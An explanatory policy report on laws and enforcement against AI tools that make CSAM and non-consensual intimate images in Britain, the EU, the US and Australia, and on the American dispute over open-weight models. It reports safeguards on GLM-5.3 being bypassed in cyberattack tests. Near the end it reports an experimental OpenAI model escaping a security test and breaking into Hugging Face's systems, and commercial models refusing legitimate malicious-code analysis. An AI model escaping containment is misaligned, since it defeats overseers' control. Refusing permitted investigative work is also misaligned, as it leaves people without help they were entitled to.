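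*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the model. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, but noted that defenders can use it too.

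Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that its closed models are safer. The comparison with Claude also partly reflects how the companies release their models, because Anthropic can add filters to a hosted model that a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 doesn't have. But in July CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, had found a similar weakness in the previous version, GLM-5.2. It described that model's safeguards as mixed and found that they allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

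A developer can improve a model's refusals in two weeks, but filtering the training data would require retraining the model from scratch. Filtering might also be less suitable for hacking than for biology, because finding and exploiting software flaws requires much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Developers that want a longer-lasting safeguard have to choose it before training begins, when they may not yet know how capable the model will be.

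## Laws and enforcement against developers, hubs, tools and users

People who run a model at home can train away its safeguards, but they still have to obey the law. The law is hard to enforce against them because other people may not know what they have made. Many laws on sexual images cover only the images, so a website may have to delete a picture but not the model that produced it.

### People who make images or keep models

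Making, possessing or distributing CSAM is already a crime in Britain, even if AI produced it, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought a newer offence into force on 6 February 2026, making it illegal in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Neither law depends on which model the person used, and the newer one can apply to people on forums whose requests go unanswered.

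The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence that concerns the model itself. Section 72 makes it illegal to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", which means a "thing" made or adapted for creating CSAM or helping to create it. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", so the offence would cover an adapter trained on abuse images even if it stayed on a home computer. The maximum sentence is five years. Section 72 applies to England and Wales, and the Act has similar sections for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

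This offence comes closer than any other British rule to governing a downloaded model, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the owner had made an image with it. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but the offence did not take effect then. In late August the official text still listed it as awaiting a start date.

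A general image model is probably outside the offence. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for making CSAM. The wording of section 72 supports this, since nobody made Stable Diffusion to produce CSAM, even though some people use it to do so. Combinations of files are harder to judge. For example, someone might have one adapter trained on ordinary photographs of a 15-year-old and another for sexual images of adults. Neither file was necessarily made for CSAM, so prosecutors might need messages or finished images to show what the owner intended. A law based only on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but it would also criminalise many people who use general models lawfully.

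American law gives more protection to what people keep at home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a possession charge against a man accused of using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children. The judge relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the possession of obscene material at home. The ruling didn't extend to photographs of real children, and the man still faced charges of producing and distributing the generated images. Prosecutors appealed, and one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

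The EU is negotiating a revised directive on child sexual abuse. The European Parliament wants it to criminalise AI systems designed or adapted primarily for such crimes, which would bring EU countries closer to the British approach. A directive takes effect through national laws, so it would not change what people may keep on their computers until those laws were in place.

Enforcing a ban on possession also requires a way to find the banned material. Since April 2026, British border officers who reasonably suspect that a traveller's device contains CSAM have been able to scan it. In earlier trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent. The factsheet reports that 70% yielded useful intelligence, a third of which concerned child protection. The scan takes about 15 seconds and compares files with a police database of known images, so it would miss newly generated ones. The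 scan isn't designed to find models either, although police might find one if a match led them to search the whole device.

Once the power takes effect, the Act will also let courts order people convicted of certain intimate-image offences to delete the images. These orders cover photographs and films but not the model that made them, so police or prosecutors would have to use another power to seize the model.

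### Nudification tools in British and EU law

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* deals with tools for making fake intimate images of adults. It took effect on 29 June 2026. The table compares it with the offence for CSAM generators.

| | CSAM generators | Generators of fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting or supplying one | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing one | Offence | No offence under this section |
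| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Defence of taking all reasonable steps to prevent misuse | No | Yes |
| In force | Not by late August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |

Under section 99, a court asks whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that someone had made or supplied the tool for this use. An uploader therefore couldn't escape the law just by calling a file "Test model", because the court could also consider where the uploader advertised it and what sample pictures came with it.

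The offence could apply to some lawful work. It covers tools for making fake intimate images of a person, whether or not that person consents. Consent is relevant only to the defence, which requires the maker to prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. A performer who published an adapter for making sexual images of herself could in principle have to rely on that defence.

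A hosted service can also use the defence more easily, because it can check identities and block uploads. Someone who publishes weights can do neither afterwards. A court might accept precautions taken before release, such as filtering the training data, or it might decide that the only reasonable step was to keep the weights private. Developers of general image models face less legal risk because a reasonable person probably wouldn't think they had made the model for this purpose.

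The offence has had little time to produce results. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), which contains guidance for the police, appeared on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect.

The EU AI Act's ban on nudification systems and systems that generate CSAM began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers people and companies that put such a system on the EU market or use one professionally. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

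The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A nudification website is clearly an AI system under this definition, but a file of weights may not be, so the ban probably reaches the author of a nudification demo more easily than a hub that stores an adapter or the developer of a general model. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited ones, so giving a nudification tool away is no defence. The Act's rules for users exclude purely personal activity, so people who make images at home are left to other criminal laws. The ban is too new to have had a measurable effect.

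### The withdrawal of nudification services from Australia

Australia has a longer record of enforcement. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British-based company that ran two of the world's most visited nudification websites. Australian schoolchildren had used the sites to make sexual images of other pupils. The company had advertised a "schoolgirl" option, and eSafety found that it had breached an Australian industry standard by lacking adequate safeguards against making child abuse material.

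Later that year the company blocked access from Australia. eSafety then described three services with about 100,000 Australian visits a month, whereas the September warning had mentioned two services with about 100,000 visitors. The two figures are not equivalent, because one person can make many visits. Commissioner Julie Inman Grant predicted that the withdrawal would have a "tangible impact" on the number of children who became victims.

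In a release from about May 2026, eSafety (2026) reported that the withdrawn services had relaunched under a new owner, with extra safety measures that included mandatory age checks. These checks address part of the original problem, since many users had been schoolchildren. They don't stop an adult from uploading a photograph of a colleague, and the regulator didn't describe any other new safeguards that might prevent this.

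Meanwhile, Australian visits to an Argentina-based nudification site had risen sharply over six months, to nearly 40,000 a month in March 2026. The other services had withdrawn during roughly the same period, so some of their users may have moved there. But even if all those visits came from former users, they would equal only about 40% of the withdrawn services' earlier traffic. The rest of that traffic could have gone to other sites, continued through VPNs, or stopped. eSafety published no traffic figures for the relaunched services, so we can't tell which was most common.

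The Argentina-based provider ignored eSafety's first approach. The regulator then gave it 14 days to introduce protections to keep children off the site. If the company refused, eSafety could seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million, although collecting them in Argentina might be difficult. eSafety could also order search engines to stop listing the site, which would be easier to enforce because those companies do business in Australia.

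| Who was involved | What changed | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The British-based company | It blocked Australians, and the services later returned with age checks under a new owner | Use a VPN, get past the age check or choose another service |
| The Argentina-based provider | It received a 14-day order after ignoring the regulator | Keep using the site if the provider ignored the order too |
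| Search engines | They faced a possible order to delist the site | Type in the address or follow a link from elsewhere |
| Hugging Face | It changed its terms for people who upload models | Use an existing copy or get one from another hub |
| A person with a downloaded model | Nothing | Keep making images, at the risk of prosecution if discovered |

The case shows that a regulator can change the behaviour of a foreign company that cares about access to the regulator's market, but that a product can return quickly under a new owner. British law has since become stricter. The same company could now be prosecuted in England for supplying such a tool from there, even if all its customers were Australian. Section 99 also covers British companies that supply these tools from abroad, but a foreign owner operating entirely outside Britain would be harder to reach.

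The Australian government announced in September 2025 that it intended to ban nudification services. Until it does, eSafety must rely on rules about child abuse material and children's access to pornography. These rules give the regulator less power over a service that keeps children out and makes images only of adults.

### Hubs that store other people's models

eSafety also has some of the most direct official evidence connecting a hub to abuse. It says Australians downloaded models from hubs such as Hugging Face and used them to make child abuse material, including images of real children and survivors of abuse. It didn't publish the number of cases or identify the models.

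After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms in late 2025 to require all account holders to take steps to minimise the risk that models they upload will produce child sexual exploitation material or terrorist propaganda. According to eSafety, Hugging Face must enforce these terms when it learns of a breach, and could face penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't.

Hugging Face's new terms don't seem to have ended the wider problem, since AI Forensics found popular demos in June 2026 that would undress people in pictures. But the test used a picture of an adult, and the new terms concern children and terrorism, so the result is evidence of a gap in the terms, not of a failure to enforce them.

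British law exempts a hub from both image-generator offences for storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it does know. This protects a company with millions of uploads from prosecution over a file it has never examined. It also means these offences don't require a hub to look for abusive models.

A report that gave a file's exact address would make it much harder for a hub to claim ignorance. But if the file had a bland name, the report might not establish what the model does unless the hub also tested its weights.

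The Act's separate offence of facilitating child sexual abuse online targets people who run or moderate services for that purpose. The maximum sentence is ten years, but prosecutors must prove that the person intended to facilitate abuse. The offence could apply to the moderator of a dark-web forum that shares CSAM models, but not to a hub that was merely careless. As of late August, the official text still listed this offence too as awaiting a start date.

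The EU's Digital Services Act also protects hosts that don't know about illegal content and act quickly once they do. It bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store. Hosts must provide a way to report illegal content and normally explain removals to the people affected, a protection that the sellers and performers cut off by payment companies often lacked. But the Act doesn't decide what is illegal. If no other law prohibits an adapter, a hub has no duty under the Act to treat it as illegal content, so the outcome of the negotiations on the child abuse directive matters for hubs as well as users.

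In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, but it doesn't protect the site from federal criminal charges. The protection fits a hub that hosts user-uploaded models fairly well. It is less clear whether it covers images made by a demo on the hub's own computers, because the user supplied only a photograph and a request, and the hub's equipment helped produce the result.

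In a letter dated 30 July 2026 and published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain how it divided responsibility for preventing misuse between itself, a demo's operator, the model's developer and any outside service. She also asked what review a demo received before it became public, and how a victim could report a demo used to make an image of her. Hassan set a deadline of 20 August but did not threaten a penalty. She is the committee's senior Democrat, but her party is in the minority, so she can put public pressure on a company but can't compel an answer on her own.

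### Websites where people share the images

Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove NCII within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. The Act's criminal ban covers publishing an image or threatening to publish it, so someone who makes an image of an adult and keeps it private doesn't commit that offence.

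Britain introduced a similar deadline on 29 June 2026 for search engines and for services where users share material. They must have systems designed to remove an intimate image, or hide it from search results, within 48 hours of a report from the person shown or someone acting for them. The duty also covers copies that the service identifies as the same or substantially the same. That wording helps with a cropped copy, but less with a new image of the same person.

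These deadlines apply to hubs only in a limited way. If a model's page includes a sexual picture of a woman made without her consent, the hub may have to delete the picture. But the British duty covers images that are a crime to share, and a model isn't such an image. So the hub could comply by deleting the picture but leave the model online, where people could use it to make more.

Short deadlines can also lead a platform to delete lawful material, because checking a claim takes time and keeping an unlawful image is risky. The British rules let a platform reject a report if it believes the image is lawful or the person reporting it isn't entitled to do so. People who report an image also get an expedited complaints process, but people whose lawful pictures are removed don't, which could matter to sex workers who depend on such pictures for their income.

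Removing images after they are shared seems to work better than acting against the tools, at least by regulators' own figures. eSafety reports a success rate of up to 98% in getting image-based abuse taken down, though "up to" suggests the rate was sometimes lower. The figure covers only cases people reported to eSafety, so it excludes images in private chats that victims never found.

### Developers of general models

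Developers face fewer direct rules on sexual images than the people who adapt their models. Testing a model for CSAM can itself be a crime, which has been an obstacle to better safeguards. In November 2025 the British government announced a plan to let authorised bodies, such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, run these tests. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) describes a group of experts who would help prevent leaks of illegal material and protect researchers' wellbeing.

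Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that ministers could make regulations creating a defence for authorised testers, which could also cover tests for NCII and extreme pornography. A government memorandum published by the UK Parliament leaves the choice of testers and the technical conditions to later administrative arrangements. The Act therefore creates a way to permit testing but doesn't itself authorise any organisation.

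A legal defence also allows testing without requiring it, so a careless developer could still release an untested model. An authorised tester could then download the open weights and examine the model without the developer's help, including after harmful fine-tuning. Testing before publication would be more useful, but it depends on the developer's cooperation.

Britain may also regulate companies that run models for the public. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *Online Safety*, the government could extend some of the duties of social networks and search engines to "AI services". *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) reports a plan to make creating and requesting fake intimate images priority offences under the Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take stronger measures against them. These changes could apply to a hosted generator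 such as Grok, but they would have less effect on a developer that only publishes weights, because other people run the resulting services.

### The American dispute over open weights

In 2026, a dispute arose in the United States over whether the government should restrict open-weight models in general. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the Trump administration considered banning or limiting them as Chinese models gained users. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions against foreign developers that copied American models through distillation (training one model on another's answers).

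Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google didn't sign at first but did within days. Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not sign. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argues that the restrictions it favoured would remove what makes such models useful. Both sides had commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open ones and agreed in September to buy Hugging Face.

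Hall (2026) writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that much of the disagreement is about control. A developer gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights, and supporters of restrictions could cite Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 as a warning.

The signatories of Nvidia's letter argued that open weights increase competition and keep customers from becoming "locked into a single provider". Masnick argues that American restrictions would push developers elsewhere to build on Chinese models. By August, Chinese open-weight models were seven of the ten most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. The figure covers only one marketplace, which may attract people looking for cheaper models, but it suggests that American rules would leave users with plenty of alternatives.

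Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers probably wouldn't stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar models. He also objected to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies. His first point is strong when equally capable foreign models are easy to obtain, but weaker if an American model is far ahead, because delaying its release could give defenders time to prepare.

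Closed models can also fail people with legitimate needs. After an experimental OpenAI model escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer, Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models. These refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model. A company that hosts its own model could fix this by giving trusted investigators special access. But Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive abilities have a much harder time getting such access than those who work on defence.

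The dispute was mainly about hacking, national security and competition with China, and the proposed restrictions would do little about sexual images. People already have copies of Stable Diffusion and Flux. Wan, the most popular model for sexual video on Civitai, comes from Alibaba, so an American limit on domestic releases wouldn't cover it. The US government could try to stop American hubs from hosting Chinese models, but that would also take them away from lawful users. The British offences avoid much of this conflict because they target models and tools made for abuse and leave most general models available.
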